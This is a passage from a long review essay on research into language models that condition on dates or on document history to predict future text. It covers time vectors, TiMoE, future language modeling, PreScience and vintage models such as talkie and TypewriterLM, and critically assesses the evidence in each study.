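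The same method did reveal gradual trends. In "I am generally ___ about the future", "concerned" and "cautious" became more likely over the three decades, while "happy" and "comfortable" became less likely. Of 25 candidate words, Duderstadt and Helm displayed the five that correlated most strongly with time, so the trends look smoother than a typical word's would. A forecaster would still want to extend such trends.

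They base their suggestion for doing so on the year embeddings. All 30 started out identical, and the training objective did not specify that 1991 comes after 1990. After training, the embeddings lay along a curve in almost perfect chronological order. Kendall's tau between their order and the calendar was 0.98, where 1 means a perfect match, so about four of the 435 possible pairs of years were in the wrong order.

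If the year embeddings lie on a curve, one could extend the curve past 2019 to calculate an embedding for 2020 instead of using an untrained one. Duderstadt and Helm conjecture that this could forecast the likelihood of future language, but they did not test it.

The ordering is limited evidence for the conjecture, because the method could recover it even if language moved in a new random direction each year. Neighbouring years would still be more alike than distant ones, but the next step would be unpredictable. Forecasting requires the path to keep some of its direction and speed, which Kendall's tau doesn't measure. Even a well-placed embedding for 2025 would be an input the rest of the model had never processed.

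One test that would take fairly little compute is to train the model on text up to 2014, continue the curve to 2019, and see whether the extrapolated embedding predicts 2019 text better than the 2014 embedding does.

TLM-1 also only fills gaps in text. Duderstadt and Helm explain why a version that writes from left to right would be harder to build. If the date comes first, the model can't infer it from the document, and if it comes later, the model has to predict the words before it without a date.

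### Moving through a model's weights

An experimenter can change the model itself instead of giving it a date. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) does this with time vectors.

 The researchers took a version of T5, trained it further on text from one period, and subtracted the original weights from the new ones:

time vector for 2015 = weights after training on 2015 text − original weights

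Adding the 2015 vector to the original weights restores the 2015 model. Mixing the vectors for 2012 and 2016 gives a model that does better on the years between, and the best mixture for 2013 contains more of the 2012 vector than the 2016 vector. The same holds for months within a year. This is interpolation, because the target lies between two periods for which the researchers had text.

To reach later years, they used an analogy. Suppose a model has learned from labelled tweets from 2015 to predict a US politician's party, and nobody has labelled any tweets from 2020. The researchers estimated the missing vector as

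party task, 2020 ≈ α₁ × (party task, 2015) + α₂ × (language, 2020) − α₃ × (language, 2015)

The language vectors come from training on unlabelled tweets. The updated models usually did better than the 2015 model on later years, and their advantage grew with the distance in time, up to five years. But the formula uses text from 2020, so it transfers a skill to a year the researchers already had text from. They also tried a range of values for each α and reported the best result for each target year, which makes the gains look larger than a user could expect. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* notes that enlarging the 2015 vector also improved results on many tasks, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with time.

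A real extrapolation would use only past text, for example by adding the change from 2014 to 2015 to the 2015 vector. The experiments on future years don't include this. Other results in the paper suggest that such a straight-line projection would be crude. Vectors for individual months resemble those from the same season in other years, so the changes are partly cyclical. Averaging the vectors for all the years in a news collection gave a perplexity of 34.70, worse than the 29.17 for a model trained on all the years together.

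### Switching off the experts from later years

Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, wanted to stop a model from using information from after a given date. They trained six separate models, which they call experts, on two-year slices of web text from 2013–2014 to 2023–2024. Each expert has 480 million parameters. For a question about 2018, the system switches off the three experts trained on text from 2019 onwards and combines the predictions of the other three:

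P(next token) = Σₖ wₖ Pₖ(next token)

The weights wₖ add up to 1. They can be equal, or a small additional network can set them according to the text.

Faro and colleagues sorted TiMoE's training pages by crawl date, as Yan and colleagues did. On a new set of 10,063 questions whose answers change over time, TiMoE's accuracy was about 3% higher than that of ordinary models with 3 billion parameters. They also report up to 15% fewer errors from using information later than the question's date. But TiMoE's average score on eight general tests was lower, at 0.496 compared with 0.525 for a single model trained on all the text.

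The same design can't adapt its predictions to a future date. No expert is too recent for 2030, so all six stay on, as they do for 2024, and the system makes the same predictions for both years when given the same text. Because it takes a weighted average of the experts' predictions, it also can't give a word a higher probability than the highest any single expert gives that word.

Choosing between complete models has the same limitation. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of contamination from later text, chooses between models in the ChronoGPT and DatedGPT series. A user who wants a model for 2030 can only choose the latest version and get its persistence forecast.

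### Why a date may barely change perplexity

Dvorkina (2025), in *Temporal Adaptation Techniques in Diachronic Language Modelling*, tested date labels in a model that generates text from left to right. The study trained versions of OLMo, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on British and Irish texts from 1710 to 1920. Different versions had different labels in front of each passage. Dvorkina then scored the labelled versions on the same test texts with the right label and with a wrong one. The last column converts the difference between the two scores into bits for a passage of 2,000 tokens.

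| Label | Perplexity, right label | Perplexity, wrong label | Cost of the wrong label (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.519 | – | – |
| Special token for a 70-year period | 17.533 | 17.634 | 17 |
| Sentence naming the period | 17.541 | 17.543 | 0.3 |
| Sentence naming the exact year | 17.537 | 17.543 | 1 |
| Year alone | 17.549 | 17.567 | 3 |

Dvorkina concludes that the models did not learn to rely on the labels. That seems right for the sentence labels, but perplexity understates the effect of the special tokens. A 17-bit difference means the model assigns the passage a probability about 100,000 times lower with the wrong period label than with the right one, but averaged over 2,000 tokens, it barely changes the perplexity.

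It is also unsurprising that the right label didn't beat having no label, because a long passage reveals its own period. An ideal predictor of undated text averages over the possible dates, so its probability for a text is at least P(t) × P(text | t) for any single date t. It follows that

bits saved by the label ≤ log₂(1 / P(t))

With three equally likely periods, the limit is 1.6 bits per passage, which would lower perplexity here by only about 0.01. Separate training runs can easily differ by more than that.

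The limit is higher for a year after the training data, because the model assigns such a year a low probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the right label could save up to about 10 bits. A later date could therefore help even if dates within the training period have a negligible benefit. In the T5 experiments, the benefit of the year grew after the training period, but mostly because the year helped the model repeat recent answers.

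Dvorkina's results also show a practical difficulty in giving a model a date past its training data. The special tokens influenced predictions the most, but there is no trained token for a period after 1920. A sentence can name any year, but the sentences had almost no effect on predictions.

Dvorkina also trained a separate copy of OLMo on each period and combined the three. This lowered perplexity to 16.96, but the combined model has three times as many parameters, so the improvement can't be attributed to the dates alone. No version was given a label later than 1920, and OLMo had already been trained on modern English.

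### Dates in the training of large generative models

Hubinger and colleagues propose training a generative model from the start on documents labelled with their date and web address. The nearest precedents are from 2019. *CTRL* (2019) describes a model trained on text that began with a control code, so that users could steer what it wrote. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue, lists dates among the things CTRL's codes can specify.

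Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) came closer to the proposal in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They built Grover, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, to study machine-written disinformation. They trained it on news from web crawls between December 2016 and March 2019, with separate fields for each article's website, publication date, authors, headline and body.

The researchers randomly divided each article's fields into two groups and trained Grover to predict one group and then the other. The date came before the body in some examples and after it in others, so Grover could learn both to write an article for a given date and to date an existing article. This avoids the difficulty that Duderstadt and Helm describe. The researchers also removed every field except the body 35% of the time, so that the model could work without the other fields.

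"Defending Against Neural Fake News" tested Grover on articles from April 2019, all published after its training data. Giving the model an article's other fields, including its date and headline, lowered perplexity on the body by 0.6 to 0.9 points, and the largest version reached a perplexity of 8.7. But the headline reveals much of the news, and the paper did not measure the effect of the date separately. Replacing the April dates with March ones would have measured it. Even then, the test would have covered only the first month after the training data.

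More recent work on labels has focused on the source of a text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* reports that, after training, adding a suitable web address to a prompt improves the model's results and can reduce harmful output. This supports the idea that labels used in training can later steer a model. The researchers did not study whether the effect survives the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

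Labels can also hurt a model's performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes experiments on artificial languages in which labels made models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short excerpt. If the same is true of dates, a model trained with date labels might be worse at working out when a short, unlabelled prompt was written. Leaving out some labels during training, as the Grover team did, might reduce this effect.

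No large generative model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been trained on date-labelled documents throughout pretraining. The proposal's central question, whether a label for a later year produces a forecast, is therefore untested at scale.

| Method | How time enters | Largest gap past training tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART with dates | A sentence, or numbers that scale learned vectors | Later Wikipedia revisions, up to 2021 | Small drop in quality; the scaled vectors had little effect on dates in the output |
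| TempoBERT | A learned token for each period | None | Right year for 9.2% of sentences, out of 40 years |
| Temporal attention | A learned vector that affects every attention score | None | Better detection of changes in word meaning |
| TLM-1 | 30 learned year tokens | None | Year embeddings almost perfectly in order; forecasting not tried |
| Time vectors | Differences between sets of weights | Five years, but using text from the target year | Better results on later years, partly from rescaling alone |
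| TiMoE | Later experts switched off | None | Fewer errors from future knowledge; 2030 is the same as 2024 |
| OLMo with date labels | A special token or ordinary text | None | Special tokens affected predictions; sentences hardly did |
| Grover | Publication date among other fields | One month | Lower perplexity from all fields together; effect of the date unknown |

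## Models built to predict next year's documents

A date token for a future year gives a model no information about what changes before that year. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, used the history itself as the input instead of a date. Their models receive a summary of how word use changed over past years, and predict the following year's documents from it. Training repeats this for one year after another, so it rewards predictions across a gap of a whole year. They call the task future language modeling:

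P(next token | earlier tokens in the document, all documents from past years)

An ordinary language model conditions its predictions on only the first of these two. The past documents contain millions of words, too many for GPT-2 to process before each prediction, so the models compress them, each in a different way.

### Turning history into a bias

Li and Flanigan started from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. At each step GPT-2 gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Their models add a number, the bias, to each score before the conversion:

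P(w) = exp(s(w) + b(w)) / Σᵥ exp(s(v) + b(v))

Here s(w) is GPT-2's score for the word w, b(w) is the bias, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A bias of 0.7 roughly doubles a word's odds relative to any word with no bias.

The simplest model computes each word's bias from the logarithms of the word's frequency in each of several past years. It does this with a small LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The same LSTM handles every word, so it can apply a pattern learned from one word's rise to other words.

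This can go beyond persistence. For example, suppose "pretraining" appeared once per 10,000 words on average over all the training years, but twice the year before last and four times last year. GPT-2, trained on all those years without dates, would predict it at about the average rate. A bias of about ln 4, or 1.4, would raise that to last year's rate, which is a persistence forecast. A bias of about ln 8, or 2.1, would continue the doubling to eight uses per 10,000 words.

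A word's frequency doesn't show how people use it. An abstract reporting that pretraining led to large improvements may reveal more about next year's papers than a count of the word "pretraining" does. The contextual model replaces each yearly frequency with the word's average embedding across all its appearances that year. The LSTM takes these averages as input and again outputs one bias per word.

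Both of these models apply the same bias at every position in a document, so a fashionable word becomes more likely even where it makes no sense. The last model adds a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the text so far. The gate can shrink the bias where the word wouldn't fit.

### Trend against persistence

The documents were abstracts from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. Li and Flanigan trained their models on 37,816 abstracts from 2003 to 2019, used abstracts from 2020 to choose settings, and tested on 5,529 from 2021. The table also gives perplexity on content words, which excludes 1,372 common words that reveal little about an abstract's ideas.

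| Model | All words, 2020 | All words, 2021 | Content words, 2020 | Content words, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained on all years | 19.97 | 22.76 | 82.59 | 102.03 |
| GPT-2 trained on the last three years | 21.08 | 21.06 | 88.75 | 92.06 |
| Bias from last year's frequencies | 19.97 | 21.23 | 83.18 | 88.38 |
| Frequency trend | 19.97 | 20.20 | 82.43 | 87.68 |
| Contextual trend | 23.47 | 23.21 | 96.64 | 102.11 |
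| Contextual trend with gate | 19.66 | 19.81 | 77.54 | 82.43 |

On the 2021 abstracts, the best model's perplexity is 2.95 points lower than that of GPT-2 trained on all years. The frequency trend alone accounts for 2.56 of those points, or about 87%. But much of that gain doesn't require forecasting. Training GPT-2 on only the last three years lowers perplexity by 1.70 points, probably because older abstracts no longer dilute the recent ones.

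The cleanest test of extrapolation compares the two models that use word frequencies. One adds a bias from last year's frequencies, which is a persistence forecast, and has a perplexity of 21.23. The other uses a trend learned over several years and has a perplexity of 20.20. The unavoidable loss cancels in this comparison, leaving a difference of about 12 bits per abstract. None of the date-token experiments showed such a clear advantage over persistence.

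But the advantage is missing in 2020, when both models score 19.97, the same as GPT-2 with no bias. In 2021, the advantage comes almost entirely from common words. On content words, the trend lowers perplexity only from 88.38 to 87.68. Even if abstracts contained only content words, that improvement would account for less than a sixth of the overall gain. The LSTM apparently learned more about changes in how researchers write abstracts than in what they study.

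The comparison isn't perfectly controlled either. An LSTM can transform frequencies more flexibly than the persistence model, which might help even if there were no trend to learn. Running the same LSTM on last year's frequencies alone would separate the effect of this flexibility from the effect of learning a trend.

The gated model is more promising for content words, where its perplexity is about 6% lower than the frequency trend's in both years. But it has no version limited to the latest year, so the results don't show how much of this gain comes from trends and how much from better use of context. The gate does matter, since the contextual model without it does worse than GPT-2 with no bias.

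### What the generated abstracts describe

Researchers in the field also rated the models' generated abstracts without knowing which model wrote each one. They judged 33% of the gated model's topics and 50% of its methods to be new, compared with 8% and 25% for GPT-2 trained on all years. They judged 17% of each model's research problems to be new.

These ratings are weak evidence of foresight. An abstract counted as new if the rater had never seen its topic or if the topic matched recent research, and a good persistence forecast would often pass that test. Li and Flanigan acknowledge that the models can't generate completely new topics, problems or methods. It is also unclear how many abstracts were rated. The paper reports 100 per model, but every rating for the gated model, the frequency trend and GPT-2 trained on all years is a rounded multiple of one twelfth, which would be unlikely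 with 100 abstracts.

The published samples look old. One from the gated model proposes a neural network that finds names in text using word embeddings and short strings of letters, an ordinary idea for a paper in about 2016. The contextual model without a gate generated an overview of a project in FP7, an EU research programme that ended in 2013. Yet a chart in the paper containing these samples shows the word "pretrain" rising steeply after 2018.

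One possible reason is that the model generates these samples without the real opening words it is given in a perplexity test. It has to generate the topic itself, and GPT-2 learned from 17 years of papers how abstracts begin.

### Larger models that receive part of the answer

Newer studies use much larger models and usually ask them to predict one particular paper. For *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected about 98,000 papers on AI from October 2023 to September 2025 and used the second year for testing. A model reads the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that most influenced the target paper, about three on average, and writes a title and abstract for the target. GPT-5 then scores their similarity to the real title and abstract from 1 to 10.

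| Text compared with the real abstract | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same category | 1.27 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on the first year's papers | 3.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained on the first year's papers | 4.03 |
| One of the target's own influential references | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 4.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.04 |
| GPT-5 | 5.64 |
| GPT-5 with tools for searching earlier papers | 5.86 |
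| A paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 |

Copying one of the references, which involves no prediction, scored 4.31. The two models trained for this task scored lower than that, and GPT-5 beat the copied reference by 1.33 points. When Claude Opus was the judge, GPT-5's lead shrank to 0.6 points.

Some predictions were very close. One target was a September 2025 paper on detecting unanswerable questions from directions in a model's internal states. GPT-5 with search tools proposed "Answerability Directions", which used much the same method, and scored 9 out of 10.

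Memory doesn't seem to explain the scores. Ajith and colleagues compared three models' scores for the month before each model's cutoff and the month after. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 4.90 to 5.06, Claude Opus 4.5 from 5.05 to 5.01, and GPT-5.2 from 5.71 to 5.60. If the models had been recalling papers, their scores should have dropped sharply after the cutoff.

However, the target paper's list of references helps a great deal, and it contains information from the future, because someone had to decide that those particular papers belonged together. A person asking for a paper from 2035 can't supply its references. When systems received only the names of the target's authors and had to pick the influential references themselves, about 6% or 7% of their top choices were right.

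In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models directly to predict a later paper's research plan from earlier papers. For each of 2,823 machine-learning papers from 2024, software extracted a research question, selected up to five of the works cited, and rewrote the paper as a plan for research not yet done. The models learned to produce the plan from the question and the cited works. At test time they received questions from 2025 papers, and each plan was scored by its similarity to the closest of ten retrieved 2025 papers.

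This training raised the score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100, a relative gain of 10.6%. Before training, the model scored 62.6 when given only the research question and 51.3 when given only the cited papers. Nearly all of its success therefore came from the research question, which software had extracted from the later paper.

The training may also have taught the model to write plans that resemble machine-learning papers of any year. Scoring the same plans against papers from 2023 would test this. If the similarity rose just as much, little of the gain would come from predicting future papers. As research proposals, the model's plans were about as good as plans derived from published papers. In 60 comparisons, experts preferred the model's plan 25 times and the other plan 25 times, with 10 ties.

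### Forecasting what a field will work on

Asking a model what researchers will study next would be closer to forecasting a whole field. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, using 52 machine learning topics and 12 monthly cutoffs. For each of the 624 combinations, a model read some of the topic's earlier papers and proposed five research ideas. Another model then checked whether papers from roughly the next four months matched the ideas in problem and method.

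GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 49% of cases when given up to 20 recent abstracts, and in 76% when given a one-paragraph summary of up to 60 papers. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B reached 95% with the summary.

A success rate of 95% is weak evidence of foresight, because vague ideas match more papers. A model that saw the ideas but not the later papers rated Qwen2.5's as considerably broader than GPT-4.1's. Among all the rated ideas, the match rate rose from 21% for the most specific to 41% for the broadest. Li, Tang and colleagues do not settle whether any of the models anticipated new work precisely. None of the 21 systems they compared is a persistence forecast, which would simply resubmit recent papers, so it is hard to tell how many matches that baseline would get.

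*PreScience* includes a numerical version of the same problem, which is to predict how much each of 202 topics' share of AI papers will change from one year to the next. Persistence, which forecasts no change, explains none of the variation between topics. Extending a straight line through the previous year's monthly counts explained 15% of it, and 19% for pairs of topics that appear in the same paper. Forecasts based on citation counts ranked the growing and shrinking topics better than the straight line did, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.52, but got the size of the changes wrong. Simple trends in what researchers study therefore contain some information about the following year, but they leave most of the change unexplained.

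Specific methods are harder to predict than topics. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to propose ways of achieving advances that scientists later made in eight disciplines. The proposals scored between 4.8 and 6.0 out of 10 for feasibility, but the best model scored only 3.3 for matching the approach that worked. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the score for specific detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2, while the score for matching rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. A detailed and plausible research paper from a newer model is therefore not much more likely than one from an older model to describe what researchers will do.

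Some mismatch is unavoidable because several methods may solve the same problem. When GPT-5.4 chose from a list of four approaches instead of proposing its own, it picked the real one 79% of the time.

### A year of papers, one day at a time

Li and Flanigan tested their models only on the next year or two. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that people could predict further ahead by repeating short predictions, and Ajith and colleagues tried this with scientific papers. Starting from the literature as of October 2024, their system generated about 250 papers a day for 365 simulated days. For each paper, it chose a team of authors and a set of earlier works, and GPT-5 wrote the title and abstract. The system added each day's papers to the literature that later papers could build on. Ajith and colleagues ran the simulation six times.

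The generated papers were less diverse than real ones from the same months. They also became less novel as the year went on when compared with everything written so far, including the system's own output. Their novelty hardly declined when compared only with the literature from before the simulation, which means the papers grew more like each other rather than drifting back towards old research.

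This is neither persistence nor a good forecast. The simulation lacked the ideas and results that real fields keep receiving from outside their own literature. The simulated authors and references were more varied than the real ones, so the narrowing probably came from GPT-5's writing. The design could be improved, for instance by giving the model what others had already written that month. The simulation is an example of errors building up over many short steps, though it covers only one year.

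### News articles and company calls

In *Time-R1*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) asked models to write news stories from future months, a task similar to requesting a document with a given date. Each model wrote headlines and summaries on eight themes for every month from August 2024 to February 2025. The researchers kept 40 varied items a month and measured each one's similarity to the closest real *New York Times* story from that month.

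Every model, from Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, averaged between 47% and 49%. The researchers' own 3-billion-parameter model, which they had trained to date events, came first with 48.9%, only 0.1 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3. This narrow range suggests that the score barely measures foresight. Almost any plausible item about a central bank or an election will be fairly similar to at least one of the hundreds of real stories. Scoring real news from August 2023 against news from August 2024 in the same way would show how well a forecast does by repeating old news.

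Predicting exact words is a stricter test. On the prediction market Kalshi, people bet on whether a company will say a particular word during its next earnings call, in which executives discuss results with investors. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 estimate these probabilities for 856 bets from 2025, a week before each call. They scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if someone said the word, 0 if nobody did). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

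| Information used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with no documents | 0.264 |
| GPT-5.1 with recent news | 0.237 |
| GPT-5.1 with the previous quarter's transcript | 0.204 |
| GPT-5.1 with both | 0.199 |
| Market price | 0.140 |

Without documents, GPT-5.1 did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Giving it the previous call helped more than twice as much as giving it news, and adding news to the call helped little more. So most of what the model could predict about the next call was what the company repeated from the previous one. The market did much better, so people could foresee much that the model missed. Combining the market price with a model estimate that started from that price lowered the score only slightly, to 0.139.

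### Which later papers are hardest to predict

Recognising a later document is easier than writing one. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) tested recognition with recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each abstract was paired with a copy whose findings had been altered, and the version with lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. The models picked the original more often than neuroscientists did, and models tuned to follow instructions or chat did worse than their base versions. So ordinary text prediction can contain information about results the model has never read.

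Each version in the test includes the real background and methods, which help the models a lot. Accuracy fell considerably when the researchers removed them. In the follow-up *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on text with its order reversed also did well, so success does not require anything like human reading.

Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, instead used perplexity to look for papers that models predict badly. They used five open models to score the abstracts of more than two million papers published after the models' training cutoffs. Replacing words with synonyms changed a paper's perplexity by less than half the standard deviation across papers, which suggests the score doesn't depend mainly on wording.

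Papers on year-end lists of scientific breakthroughs had higher perplexity than average, and so did papers that a panel of 11 scientists called surprising. At conferences with public reviews, award-winning papers had higher perplexity than the rest. Reviewers of high-perplexity papers used words like "perhaps" and "might" more often, and their ratings varied more.

This is discouraging for someone asking a model for future research. A model's most probable continuation is a paper with low perplexity, and breakthroughs in the sciences tend not to be low-perplexity papers. Asking for a typical alignment paper from 2030 would favour work that departs least from what the model has already learned. The pattern is reversed in the arts and humanities, where the least surprising work receives the most praise and citations.

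Choosing the least probable outputs wouldn't solve the problem. Papers with the highest perplexity were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most dismissed work, and the correlation between perplexity and average review scores was as low as 0.03 for some models. Perplexity also combines avoidable and unavoidable loss, so a high score doesn't mean that nobody could have foreseen the discovery.

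## Models trained only on old text, tested on what came after

Researchers can use later history as a natural experiment to test vintage models. The twentieth century provides outcomes at every distance up to about a hundred years after the training data ends.

Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1930 would take much less compute than training a new one, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when later events are only indirectly relevant to a question.

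Even a model trained only on old text can be tested on only one version of the twentieth century, whose events depend on each other. A model that failed to predict the Second World War would probably also miss the United Nations and the division of Germany. A thousand historical events therefore provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

### Talkie and the surprise test

The largest vintage model in April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because works published through 1930 are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation.

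One test of how well talkie anticipates later events used nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". It measured talkie's loss on each description in bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. A byte is about one letter of English. Length in bytes doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens, so this measure allows comparisons between models that split it differently.

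Talkie's average loss was higher for events after 1930. The increase was largest for the 1950s and 1960s, and after that the loss levelled off. The published curve covers only talkie. The same curve for the twin would show whether descriptions of later events are harder to predict even for a model trained on text about them. Levine and colleagues have released the twin, so other researchers could run this test, but according to the software page for talkie-lm, the two training collections also differ in subject matter.

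### A model from 1913

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test and did include a modern model. They trained their own 7.24-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, about 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. For the test, they collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. They scored each model on the description of an event together with a closing phrase such as "This took place in 1964".

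| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Bits per byte, events before cutoff | Bits per byte, events after cutoff | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 19% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 40% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 30% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 42% |

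Llama 3.1, the modern model, is a rough same-period control. Its loss stays about level across the three centuries and falls slightly for more recent events. So later events aren't harder to predict for a model trained on text about them, and the vintage models' loss rises mostly because their training data lacks that text.

The vintage models' loss starts to rise shortly before their cutoffs. For TypewriterLM, this may be because most of its training text is from the nineteenth century, and books about an event often appear years after it.

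TimeCapsuleLLM's loss rises the least of any model in the table, but it also predicts events from before its cutoff worst, so a small rise doesn't indicate foresight. Llama's loss rises about as much for events in the two years after its cutoff as talkie's does for events in the 95 years after its own. This is weak evidence because only 38 events fall after Llama's cutoff, but it suggests that most of the rise caused by lacking later text may occur almost immediately after the cutoff.

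### What the plateau can mean

Talkie's loss levels off after the 1960s, perhaps simply because it is close to a ceiling, rather than because the model anticipates 2000 as well as 1965. Once all the new names in a description are unfamiliar, it makes little difference whether they date from 1965 or 2005. A model can always spell out an unfamiliar name piece by piece, which limits how much the name adds to the loss. In the Polish experiments described below, the loss on words from after the cutoff was about 4 bits per byte. If such words made up a sixth of a description and the loss on the rest was 1.1 bits per byte, the average would be about 1.6, close to talkie's loss on later events in the table.

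Even an ideal forecaster's loss could level off. Text from 1930 offers some evidence of who might hold power in 1935, but almost none of who will hold it in 1975 or 2005. Beyond some number of years, the unavoidable loss on names would stop growing.

The choice of events matters too. Newspaper editors picked them because modern readers find them memorable, and the mix of topics may differ between decades. If the 1960s had many space flights and later decades had more elections and deaths of famous people, the loss could level off or fall even if the model can't predict future events.

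Modern editors also wrote the descriptions. Duderstadt and Helm, whose work inspired the surprise test, call the bias introduced by a prompt's wording "query anachronism". Luo and colleagues measured the effect of wording with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. When they rewrote the scenes in the prose of around 1800, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, and the modern model Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Talkie's accuracy hardly changed. Modern wording probably raises TypewriterLM's loss on events from every century, but it can explain the rise after 1913 only if descriptions of later events use more modern words.

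The closing phrase may account for part of the rise in loss on the 1913 test. The description "Civil Rights Act abolishes segregation in the USA" is about 75 characters long with its closing phrase. At TypewriterLM's average rise of 0.37 bits per byte, a text of that length would have a rise of about 28 bits. If saying that the event "took place" in 1964 added 10 bits to the loss, the year alone would account for over a third of that rise. Those 10 bits would reflect what the model has learned about when the present is, not whether it could foresee the event.

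The year comes last, so it also can't help the model predict the description. Putting the year first would turn the surprise test into a test of extrapolation. For an event from 1964, a researcher could score the description once after "In 1964" and once after "In 1913", and check whether the true year lowers the loss on words such as "aircraft" or "television".

### What talkie wrote about 2026

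A version of talkie tuned for conversation answers questions about the future directly. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...*, it predicted that by 2026 Europe would have a billion inhabitants, iron railroads would cross the continent, and steamships would take ten days between London and New York.

Only the first of these looks like extrapolation. Europe had a little over half a billion people in 1930, after more than doubling in a century, so predicting a billion by 2026 continues the trend. The real population is about three quarters of a billion, because birth rates fell.

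Railroads already existed in 1930. The prediction of ten-day steamship crossings is worse than a persistence forecast, which would assume no change from 1930, when the fastest liners crossed the Atlantic in about five days. Ten days was typical of the mid-nineteenth century. This resembles the averaging in the T5 models trained without dates. The Decoder compares the whole answer to a Victorian futurist novel. That comparison suggests a counterfactual present, but a single conversation can't establish how often this happens.

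When someone asked whether there would be a second world war, talkie predicted that there would not, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Its answer also included a warning about lasting animosities, with China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and Italy took part in the invasion of Yugoslavia in 1941.

This is a reasonable answer for a well-read person in 1930, and its doubts are sensible. But a "no" followed by warnings would look partly right whatever happened. To score such forecasts, a researcher would need probabilities for many possible wars, including ones that never broke out. Talkie's training text also contains some information about the Second World War, so the flashpoints it names may not be predictions.

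### Later inventions and programming

Levine and colleagues propose testing whether vintage models can come up with inventions made after their cutoffs, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested a harder test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

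In the late 1930s, Claude Shannon showed that electric circuits can carry out George Boole's logic, which became a foundation of computing. In a simpler test, Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, asked talkie whether circuits and Boole's logic might correspond in some way, and it answered "I think not".

Sloan says this isn't a fair test, because nobody has trained talkie to reason at length before answering. The test also asks only for the most likely answer, which doesn't show whether a model could work out a better one. Most educated people in 1930 would probably have given the same answer as talkie, so it may be a good prediction of text from the period.

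Success is easier to measure on the programming test. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models several Python functions as examples, then asked them to write a new one. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For example, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

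This is generalization to an unfamiliar task, but it isn't extrapolation in time. The prompt contains examples from after the model's training data ends, and the model continues their pattern. Someone who asks for a document from 2050 has no examples from 2050 to provide.

### The Berlin Wall that fell in 1896

*Wieszcz-XIX* provides the clearest documented example of a model interpreting later events in terms of the past. Szymon Kocur trained three models, with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters, on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, then gave the largest one eight prompts whose natural completion is a fact from after 1918.

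When prompted about events after its training data, the model produced the closest thing in its training text. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It gave 1669 as the year Poland entered the European Union and described the union as a dynastic one. It dated the heaviest fighting of the 1944 Warsaw Uprising to 1830/1, the date of an earlier uprising.

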